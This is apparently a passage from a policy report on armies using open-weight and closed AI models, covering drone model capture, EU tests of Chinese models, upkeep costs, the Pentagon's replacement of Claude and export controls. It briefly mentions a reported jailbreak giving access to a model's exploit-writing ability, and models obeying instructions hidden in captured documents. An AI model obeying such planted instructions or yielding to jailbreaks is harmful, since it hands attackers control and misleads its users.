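An army that uses drones has to assume that the enemy will recover some of them. It may then lose as much information as Russia did with the unencrypted module in Zaporizhzhia. The enemy could also test camouflage against a captured vision model until the model stopped recognising a tank. If the drones use an unmodified public model, the enemy can do this without capturing anything.

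Encryption is the main defence against someone extracting the model from a downed drone, but the drone has to decrypt the model to use it. The crew can load the key just before launch into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. If a crash cuts the power, only the encrypted file remains, although a skilled laboratory might still recover the key from a drone that landed intact.

### The European tests of Chinese models

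In October 2026, two European Union bodies were testing Chinese open-weight models. Politico first reported the tests, citing three EU officials, and LB.ua gives a detailed account of its report. European Commission spokesman Maciej Berestecki confirmed that the Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house research service, was comparing the abilities, limits and risks of models from China, the United States and Europe. The centre ran the Chinese models on its own secure research infrastructure, without negotiating special access or licences with their developers. Berestecki added that the Commission did not plan to use the models itself.

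The head of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said his team was also experimenting with several Chinese models. Webtekno reports that ENISA ran them on air-gapped machines and kept the models' names secret. The European Commission's July 2026 plan for AI and cybersecurity had already assigned the two bodies to build a secure platform for testing AI, including in simulated environments. The accounts of the October tests describe how the agencies ran the models but give no results.

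ENISA had a much harder time getting access to a closed model. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced its Mythos technology and three months after the company agreed in principle to provide access. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch. With open weights, testing can start on the day of release without the developer's permission.

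Some European companies are adopting Chinese models without waiting for the agencies. The German search engine Ecosia dropped Mistral that same week for open models that included Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială*. Ecosia said the change had roughly halved its costs and improved its service. A backdoor would do less harm to a search engine than to a defence ministry, but these savings will tempt ministries too.

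### A foreign file compared with a foreign service

A closed service can also have a backdoor or a slant, and its users have fewer ways to look for one. Its provider can also change the model at any time. If a foreign government wanted to mislead one ministry during a crisis, it could order the provider to give that ministry's account a different model for a week, and other users would see nothing unusual. The developer of an open-weight model has to add any hidden behaviour before knowing what the crisis will be, and anyone can examine the released file. The developer can't change a ministry's copy once the ministry has downloaded it.

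A closed service has the advantage that its provider handles security, whereas a small ministry running a local model may have only a few people who know how to secure it. But the customer benefits from that protection only while it can trust the provider and still has access to the service. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports that in June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models.

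CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would only replace one European dependency with another. That warning holds for future models, which China may decide not to publish, but applies less to a model already on a ministry's servers, where the remaining danger is what the file might contain.

For secret work, a small state can manage the risks of a foreign open-weight model better than those of a foreign AI service. It can isolate the servers, restrict what the model may do, and check important answers against a second model. These measures take discipline and some skilled staff, but they don't require anyone's permission. The state has no comparable way to stop a foreign provider from reading its questions or closing its account, and it has little bargaining power to prevent either, given that even the EU waited five months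 for Mythos 5.

For unclassified work, a ministry without security specialists would probably be safer renting a closed model from an ally than running a downloaded model on a badly configured server, as long as it could carry on without the service if it lost access.

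## Keeping a local model working

An army has to pay to maintain a local model every year, even though the model file was free. It has to keep the model current as the enemy's equipment and language change, fix flaws in the software around it, and decide when to move to a better model.

### One system over a year

Suppose that in January a small state's defence ministry installs a large open-weight model on one server in an air-gapped network. A thousand officers use it to translate intercepted messages and ask questions about stored intelligence reports.

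By March the enemy has moved several brigades, and the model can get their new positions only from the document store. Clerks have to add new reports every day and mark or remove old ones. Otherwise, the search program may retrieve last year's positions along with this year's.

When a new jamming vehicle appears at the front, enemy soldiers may give it a nickname that the model translates literally. A glossary entry fixes that one word, but if the slang has changed more widely, linguists have to correct several hundred translations for engineers to fine-tune the model on. Finding and checking the examples could take weeks.

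In July, the developers of the program that runs the model fix a security flaw. Engineers carry the patch across the air gap and test it on a spare server. Even a routine patch can change the model's answers, for example by changing how the program formats a document before passing it to the model.

In October a better base model comes out. The small LoRA addition that the engineers trained in May works only with the old model, so they have to train a new one from the saved examples. They also have to revise prompts that relied on the old model's behavior. If they replace the search model too, they must convert every stored document into lists of numbers again, because lists from two different search models can't be compared.

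The ministry has to retest the system after each of these changes. If the old version gets 10% of questions wrong, the ministry needs about 680 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. An expert who takes five minutes to mark each answer would need 57 hours per version. Marking the tests after the changes in May, July and October would take 170 hours in total, or more than four working weeks, for one language and one kind of task.

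Automatic marking can reduce that time when each question has a clear answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the US military to make repeated testing a regular practice instead of a series of pilots.

Users also have to adjust when a model is replaced. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people come to trust machines too much, worries that people will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Officers who adapted their work most closely to the old model have the most to relearn.

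### The work a provider would otherwise do

The US Air Force has published an unusually full list of the work involved in running a military chatbot. According to Nordot, its NIPRGPT system, on the Pentagon's unclassified network, began in 2024 with open models that the Air Force hosted itself but did not train. The system needed a formal authority to operate, based on independent security assessments, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). A military red team, whose job is to attack its own side's systems, tested the servers and the models. A defence agency watched for intrusions, engineers and developers dealt with faults, and security officers oversaw the whole system.

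A closed provider does much of the maintenance for its customers. It keeps the servers running, replaces failed chips, tests new versions and responds to attacks. The customer still has to test the model on its own tasks and approve the connection to its networks.

Even without a provider, a small team can serve many people. The US Army's CamoGPT had 75,000 users in August 2025 and a team of eight (three service members and five contractors). The team trained no models and hosted published ones from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral, according to Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*. But CamoGPT was still a prototype, and its team could use the Army's existing networks and security staff, which a small state might have to build up.

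France has spent more to develop its own expertise. In December 2024, its defence ministry launched GenIAl.intradef, a set of chat, translation and summary tools. The tools run on the ministry's own infrastructure and use open-weight models that staff regularly replace. They passed 100,000 users in late 2025. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) reports that the ministry used its own experts to avoid contractors' delays and costs. The ministry has since signed an agreement with Mistral for more specialised military systems.

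A separate French agency, AMIAD, coordinates all the ministry's AI projects. The government planned to give it about €300 million a year and its own supercomputer (Research Professional News, *Amiad will house 300 technical and research staff*). AMIAD had 105 staff in January 2025, its director told parliament (transcript in Theatrum Belli, *Audition du directeur de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)*, 2025), and it aimed to recruit 300 by the end of 2026 (Ministère des Armées, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*). The budget shows how much a medium-sized power will pay for staff who can build and maintain such systems, though it covers research and new weapons as well as upkeep, so the cost of one chatbot can't be worked out from it. Some small states spend less than €300 million a year on their entire armed forces.

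The American services have moved towards managed platforms. The Army now buys access to more than 23 models, including open ones, through a contractor. The contract is capped at $49 million over five years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. The Army's CamoGPT is again a research tool, as DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) reports.

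Running a model locally protects users from a provider withdrawing it, but their own ministry can still shut it down. The Air Force decided to close its generative AI platform, NIPRGPT, on 31 December 2025, after more than 700,000 people had used it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users had three weeks to move to a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil, and had no tool to export their files and workflows.

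### How long a replacement takes on classified networks

The best-documented replacement of a model on classified networks involved a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. In March 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the US defence secretary formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. Replacing an open-weight model would have involved much of the same work.

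Installing another model takes minutes, according to Scientific American, but changing everything connected to it takes far longer. Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows that programmers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir, which makes Maven, had to rebuild parts of the software. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel.

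Early estimates of how long replacing Anthropic's products would take varied widely. The Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The head of a security company told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On 10 September, a senior official said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

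The whole change therefore took about seven months. The official, Emil Michael, said Maven had switched months earlier. But people familiar with the Pentagon's work told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several said it was built into Maven (Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The date of Maven's switch remains uncertain because the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, had a reason to present the change as easy.

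Seven months was quick for the Pentagon, which had an order from the top and several large American suppliers ready to step in. A small ministry would have fewer people to do the work, but far fewer systems to change.

Michael's remedy is to keep several models in use so that the Pentagon never again depends on one. Suddenly losing a model then does less harm, but staff have to test and approve each one and repeat the work when new versions arrive.

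Slow approval, like slow procurement, can put an army much further behind than its choice of open weights does. Suppose an open-weight model is $L$ months behind the best closed model on its release, approval takes $A$ months, and the army then uses the model for $T$ months before replacing it. While in use, the model is on average

$$L + A + \frac{T}{2}$$

months behind. With a three-month lag, one month for approval and a new model every four months, the average is six months. With 15 months for approval and a new model once a year, it is 24 months.

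The Pentagon (US Department of War, 2026) wants the newest models in service within 30 days of release. Its strategy memo lists security approvals, testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The department accepts more risk in return for speed. Some of the paperwork probably adds little safety, but an army that cuts testing will discover some faults during operations, such as a new model inventing unit names or obeying instructions hidden in a captured document.

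### Closed networks and front-line units

If an installation fails because a software component is missing, staff on a classified network can't simply download it. They have to bring it in like any other update, and may then find that it needs another component. Schuyler Moore, a former chief technology officer of US Central Command, compared working on such a network to working in "a barren wasteland", according to GovCIO's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs* (2025). Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes many months.

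Front-line units may have no dependable link. Over a 2-megabit-per-second radio link, the 15 GB file of a 30-billion-parameter model would take about 17 hours to arrive, even without jamming or other traffic. A 100 MB LoRA adapter would take about seven minutes, so an army can send small corrections by radio and deliver new base models by vehicle or when a unit rotates to the rear.

Some laptops will miss an update, and two companies in the same battalion may then get different translations of the same message, so headquarters needs a record of which version each unit has. Headquarters also learns of mistakes late, because somebody has to collect the logs from disconnected laptops first.

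### Recognition software that must change within weeks

An out-of-date model is a nuisance in a staff assistant, but it makes a weapon useless if it can no longer recognise targets. Ukraine's developers get footage and complaints from front-line units quickly enough to retrain their models within a few months. Peacetime forces have found this harder. The US Navy used to need six months to update the models its underwater drones use to recognise targets.

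A project called AMMO cut this to a few days, a 97% reduction, which the Navy demonstrated at an exercise in autumn 2023 (Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*). According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* page, software monitors the model's performance and staff get new data off the vehicle. Developers then retrain the model, convert it for the vehicle's chip, check it and load it back. Five companies supplied the tools and were due to receive production contracts, Verdict reports. The published figures don't include the new models' accuracy.

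Small vision models are in some ways easier to update than language models. The smallest version of YOLOv8 takes up only 6 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a computer can check its answers against labelled images. But a network that has learned to recognise a new decoy may get worse at tasks it used to do well, such as telling an ambulance from an armoured vehicle. For testers to be 95% confident that it mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles less than once in 1,000 cases, it has to classify about 3,000 varied images of ambulances without error ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). A force that retrains every two weeks needs those images ready in advance, and has to add new ones so that developers don't tune the network to the test.

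### Contracts meant to make changes cheaper

On 2 December 2026 the British government announced two contracts that address different parts of the burden of maintaining local models. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the defence company Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The work extends Cobalt, a platform for coordinating missions that the Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use.

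The other winner, Doubleword, has a £2 million contract to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure over 18 months. The contract is for government in general, not only defence. Doubleword tripled efficiency in earlier work on the Isambard-AI supercomputer and now aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. The Cabinet Office says further contracts will follow from a round that opens on 7 December.

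Both contracts are too new to have results. If Arondite succeeds, engineers will no longer have to rewrite the connections between a model and the software around it, which was part of Palantir's problem with Maven. They will still have to revise prompts, retest the system and help users adjust. Doubleword could spare departments from running their own servers, though a laptop at the front can't connect to a shared national service.

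Britain has also tried to reduce the cost of testing. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a shared platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The platform helps officials choose candidates for fuller testing before deployment. A British military AI taskforce has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls so that it can work faster, according to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*.

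Other governments are using their purchasing power. The American memo requires connections that another company can use without the main contractor's help. France's arms procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses so it can demand systems that accept AI from start-ups and from the ministry's own agency, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

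Open weights help with maintenance because any competent firm can retune the model. CSIS points out that a closed developer is unlikely to give its weights to a rival maintenance company, and that the customer might have to certify both firms.

### Whether AI is making upkeep cheaper

Much of the ministry's work over the year is programming, which AI now does well. A coding agent can adapt the software to a new model, rewrite the prompts, run the tests overnight and list every answer that changed. Pentagon staff widely used Claude to write code before the ban. Small models can also check whether the retrieved documents support an answer, as an opinion article in Daily Sabah (2026) proposes. Hugging Face's use of AI agents after its break-in suggests that incident response is getting cheaper too.

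Producing data that an army can trust is harder to automate. AI can write thousands of test questions about an enemy brigade, but somebody has to establish where the brigade really was. If one model writes the questions and marks the answers, it may make the same mistakes in both. Officers also have to judge whether a faster model is worth a few more errors, and an official has to take responsibility for putting it into service.

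Ministries can make this human work hard to see. Britain's defence ministry doesn't track AI use centrally and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). The hours they spend checking then don't appear in any AI budget, and nobody can easily tell which mistakes recur.

Suppose a team spends half its time on software and half on data, judgement, approvals and users. If AI makes the software work five times faster, the total time falls to 60% of the original. Even if the software work took no time, half would remain. The ministry might also update twice as often, and the non-software work alone would then take as much time as all the work did originally. The time needed for each update is therefore very likely falling, but the total time spent each year may not be.

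### Costs that grow with the force and costs that don't

A force with 75 times as many users doesn't need 75 times as many security assessments. The illustration below assumes that eight staff, each costing $100,000 a year, can run a system for either 1,000 or 75,000 users. It also assumes that each user spends four hours a year learning about changes, at $40 an hour. Each force has one eight-chip server per 1,000 users, plus one spare server, and the chips in each server cost $320,000 and last five years.

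| Yearly cost | 1,000 users | 75,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Users' time | $160,000 | $12 million |
| Chips | $128,000 | $4.9 million |
| Total per user | about $1,090 | about $240 |

The core team accounts for 74% of the small force's costs and 5% of the large one's. A real system with 75,000 users would need more support staff, which would narrow the difference somewhat. Electricity and help desk costs also grow with use, while the costs of security assessments, test questions and adapting a new base model stay roughly the same.

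Some of the work of maintaining a local model depends on the variety of an army's languages, networks and equipment rather than on the army's size. Each language needs its own test questions, each network needs its own installation, and each type of drone camera may need its own recognition model. A small army with equipment from five countries can therefore have a harder job than a larger one with standardized equipment.

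Wages are lower in many small states, but experienced AI engineers can often find work abroad or at private companies. A team of two or three would cost less, but it would be short-staffed if one of them left or fell ill. Keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training.

The easiest way for a small state to cut maintenance costs is to make fewer changes. It could update its documents every day, install urgent security patches, and replace the base model only when a new one does clearly better on the state's own tests. A year-old model may be good enough for translation and summaries. Cyber defence and target recognition allow less delay, because an enemy can change its methods at any time and make the old version ineffective.

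## Who can cut off supply

An army that rents a closed model can keep using it only if the company that runs it and the government that regulates that company both consent. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes, and in June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two most powerful models. A state that runs a downloaded model can't be cut off in either way, but it still depends on somebody to publish the next model.

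### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

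On 26 June the US Commerce Department let a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Five US senators recount these events in an August letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) and object that the negotiations were not public. A foreign defence ministry would have been without both models for the whole 18 days.

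The order probably did little practical damage. Fable 5 had come out only that week, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could go back to the models they had used a few days earlier. But the order took effect immediately. A headquarters that had built its intelligence work around a model would have had hours to find a substitute, whereas the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

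Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites reports of a more serious bypass that gave access to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder account, though the senators' letter also refers to a narrow jailbreak.

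The order rested on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it require a particular company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

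Mayer Brown's lawyers considered this use of the provisions unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. The rule on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while the order applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Courts rarely decide a case within 18 days, so a foreign ministry could hardly rely on such a lawsuit.

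### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department began earlier in the year. The department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", according to *Anthropic cuts off access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Anthropic insisted on excluding domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. In March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and began moving to other models.

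The Pentagon left Anthropic because it wouldn't accept the company's terms. Anthropic did not switch off any military system, so the case shows that a provider can restrict a military customer, but not that it would stop supplying one in wartime. A small state with no other supplier ready to take over would probably have to accept the provider's terms or do without the model.

No supplier can enforce such terms on a downloaded model. This helps the army but removes a protection for the people it might use the model against. A government doesn't need any company's consent to monitor its citizens with a local model.

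*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case for open weights made by Chinese legal scholars. A foreign closed model sends data abroad, its users can't inspect it, and its owner can cut them off. The scholars argue that a domestic closed model solves the data and inspection problems, but its owner can still cut users off. A domestic cut-off is less likely because a government has more power over a company at home, although the Pentagon's dispute was with a domestic supplier.

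### How other states responded

Some governments were preparing for this before June. In February, the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) observed that many countries were developing AI in case the United States restricted access or used their dependence as leverage. Its index of these efforts lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

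On 7 July, a week after the United States lifted the order, Ukraine said it would favour AI it can run on its own servers, both for the military and for government services and businesses, according to Reuters' *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*. Roman Kyslyi, the chief AI officer at the Ministry of Digital Transformation, said the American order had confirmed that AI sovereignty was necessary.

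Ukraine's policy concerns who controls the servers. Kyslyi said that a model's origin was not decisive and that a vendor willing to install its model on Ukrainian infrastructure would face no restrictions. A developer of closed models could therefore qualify by supplying a copy to run there, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models under their own control.

Ukraine doesn't yet follow this preference everywhere. The assistant in Diia, its app for government services, runs on Google's closed Gemini model through servers in the European Union. Google supplies the service free, and Ukraine removes personal data from questions before sending them. Kyslyi called the arrangement an interim solution.

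Ukraine and the telecoms company Kyivstar are also building a national model based on Google's open-weight Gemma. It is meant for government services, private companies and the military. In July it was still in development, with release planned for the autumn. The ministry had compared Gemma with Mistral's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Kyslyi said that Gemma and Mistral matched models available only remotely on many tests. Google can't withdraw the copy that Ukraine adapts, but when that copy becomes outdated, Ukraine will need a new Gemma or a different base model.

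The Japanese company Sakana advertises its Fugu Ultra model as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reports. But some models partly funded by Japan's government are built on Chinese ones. Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model at its launch in March, turned out to be an adaptation of DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Both countries can keep the models they have already adapted, but they rely on Chinese companies for improved base models.

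Specialists cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) expected the June order to push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models, at least slightly. The evidence that this happened is weak. The senators point out that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order, but new Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 came out the same month and could also have attracted investors.

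### Beijing's power over the next release

In July, Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all up-to-date open-weight language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* Releases from Amazon, Meta and Mistral have since given users more choice, but the strongest open-weight model is still Chinese.

That month Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Reuters cited unnamed sources, who said the limits might apply only to future models.

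The talks didn't stop the releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3 later in July, and Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3. Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that observers had been predicting a Chinese clampdown since January 2025.

Beijing has good reasons to let the releases continue. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder told investors China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and gives Chinese chipmakers models to optimise their products for. It also brings Chinese companies foreign users who wouldn't trust a service based in China. An engineer at Z.ai argued that publication carries little risk for China, since most people lack the hardware to run the largest models and the United States already has better ones. That argument will weaken as the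 hardware gets cheaper and Chinese models improve.

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds for large models, any one of which would bring a model under the restrictions:

- at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
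- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by then. The largest had used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. The third threshold is vaguer, because the draft doesn't name the rankings that count.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's draft curbs treat open weights leniently, excluding technology that is already public and promising automatic licences for open-source exports. Colville adds in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that small-scale use on a customer's own device would need no licence, which may cover compressed models on laptops.

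| How a foreign user gets a restricted Chinese model | Licence under the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website or programming interface | None |
| Weights that are already public | None |
| Lightweight copy on the user's device | None |
| New open-weight release | Automatic |
| Provider's own servers abroad | Possibly automatic |
| Unpublished model on the customer's large servers | Ordinary |

China usually issues automatic licences for goods in ten working days, according to Colville, but it has no procedure yet for technology. Two weeks would add little to a lag of several months. But a future government could slow the process. In 2025 the Commerce Ministry badly disrupted the world's supply of rare earths just by handling ordinary export licences slowly.

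In the meantime, companies must register transfers of the listed technologies before making them. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether publishing a model counts as a transfer, although the form includes a question about exports made without a contract. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, less than three weeks after the requirement took effect. The new system therefore didn't prevent the release of at least one model well above the threshold.

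The draft's outright bans may matter more to armed forces than its licences. They cover AI that is highly capable of writing and running malicious code or evading cyber defences, as well as advanced agents for the military and other highly sensitive uses. Technology that is already public is exempt. But automatic licences would apply only to restricted technology, not banned technology, so a laboratory apparently couldn't publish a new model that fell under a ban. It might have to remove hacking material before publishing, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. China could therefore keep supplying translation and office models while holding back the cyber models that armies would find hardest to replace.

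India has to consider restrictions from both countries. Its government has funded domestic models through the IndiaAI Mission since 2024, but Indian businesses also use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that China's draft export controls make future releases and their commercial use uncertain for these businesses. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, says Beijing would require licences for transferring weights, which gives control away, but not for online access, which keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider. A defence ministry therefore needs its own copy of the weights if it wants to avoid being cut off.

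### Companies that keep their newest models closed

A developer can also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about income from the online service.

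OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept its successor, GPT-3, closed, and did not publish another large language model's weights until gpt-oss in August 2025. An army that had planned around OpenAI's open releases would have waited almost six years for an upgrade. Ukraine's national model depends on Google's Gemma. Google keeps its stronger Gemini models closed, so it could stop releasing Gemma without affecting its main business.

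### Why governments struggle to control a published file

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified software and technology from US export rules once anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, for example from a public website. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The US government could add a similar exception for model weights, but so far it has not.

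In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies, but it explicitly required none for open-weight models. The bureau reasoned that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, so the control had to keep closed models' weights from getting out.

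The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight one, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Because open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months, the rule would have stopped covering a closed model about four months after its release. A few months can matter in cyber operations, so *The open weight paradox* goes a little too far when it calls the rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions. But the rule could not have kept any level of ability from foreign armies for long.

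The rule never took practical effect. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026 through a new rule about renting chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A voluntary US scheme for reviewing models before release, described by Tech Brew in August, also leaves out open-weight models. One likely reason is that reviewing safeguards achieves little if users can remove them.

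A government that tried to control a published file would have very little time. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Authorities could order Hugging Face to delete its copy, but other sites and private users would keep theirs. A filter based on the original file's checksum would miss fine-tuned copies, and Cheung and Wang report that Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

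Controls on companies work better than controls on model files. A ban could stop American cloud providers from hosting a Chinese model, or American contractors from building it into the systems they sell to allies. By July some people in Washington wanted to ban open-weight models by country of origin, although Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Like Meta's old prohibition on military use of Llama, such a ban would mainly restrain American companies. A foreign army that already had the file and its own servers could keep running the model.

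### How long the last download would stay useful

If China alone stopped publishing models, an army could switch to an American or European one. Judging by how far Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed at release, the army would lose a little under four months of progress.

A halt by every publisher is much less likely, because the companies are in several countries and have different reasons to publish. If it did happen, an army's model would fall another month behind the best closed one every month, so a three-month lag would grow to 15 months after a year. Slow approvals can already leave an army 24 months behind.

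A downloaded model doesn't wear out. With the usual upkeep, an army that lost access to new open-weight models could probably keep using its last one for translation and summaries for several years. Engineers would eventually have to make the old model work on new chips. Closed models would keep improving, but a summary good enough for an intelligence officer in 2026 would often still be good enough in 2029.

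Small vision models depend even less on new releases. Much of Ukraine's drone software in early 2025 was based on YOLOv8, which was then two years old. Developers with fresh footage could keep retraining it even if nobody published another base model. A state without such footage would have trouble much sooner, even if new base models kept coming out.

Cyber operations would suffer first. On Mozilla's figures for task length (a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling every 5.5 months), a year after releases stopped the best closed model could handle tasks about

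$$2^{(4.4+12)/5.5} \approx 8$$

times as long as the last open-weight model could, up from 1.7 times at the start. If the open-weight model could manage 7-hour tasks, the closed one would by then manage tasks of about 55 hours.

These figures are for a 50% success rate on general software tasks, and the pace could change. But they suggest that a cyber unit could rely on its last download for months rather than years against an opponent with the newest closed models. If the opponent learned to hijack that public model, the unit also couldn't switch to a more resistant one.

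A state can prepare by saving models before it needs them. Kimi K3 fits on a single 2-terabyte drive, so even a ministry that can't yet afford the servers can keep a copy. It should also save the program that runs the model, the fine-tuning tools and the developer's checksums, since any of these could disappear from the internet along with the model. Saving several models would be more useful than saving one, because someone might find a flaw in the ministry's first choice after its developer had stopped publishing replacements.

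## Who gains relative to whom

A ministry that has saved a good open-weight model on its own drives has made an absolute gain, meaning it is better off than it was before. But this may not be a relative gain, an improvement compared with its rivals, because they can download the same file.

Suppose an army's benefit from AI equals the quality of its model multiplied by the value of its complements. A strong state with a model of quality 1 and complements worth 100 gets a benefit of 100, while a weak state with a model of quality 0.2 and complements worth 10 gets 2. If somebody then publishes a model of quality 1, the weak state's benefit rises to 10 and the strong state's stays at 100, so the ratio between them falls from 50 to 10.

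But suppose both states already had models of quality 0.2. They then start at 20 and 2, and publication raises them to 100 and 10. The weak state gains 8 points, as before, but the ratio stays at 10 and the strong state's lead grows from 18 points to 90. Relative gains therefore depend on who lacked a good model before the release and on what other resources each state has to use with the model.

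There are four main claims about who gains from open-weight models: that they help small states catch up with stronger ones, that they favour whoever has the most of the other resources needed to use them, that they mainly help a rival great power get around chip controls, and that armed groups gain most. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because some people measure how much an actor has gained from a starting point of nothing, while others measure how far it still is behind the strongest.

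### The case for small states

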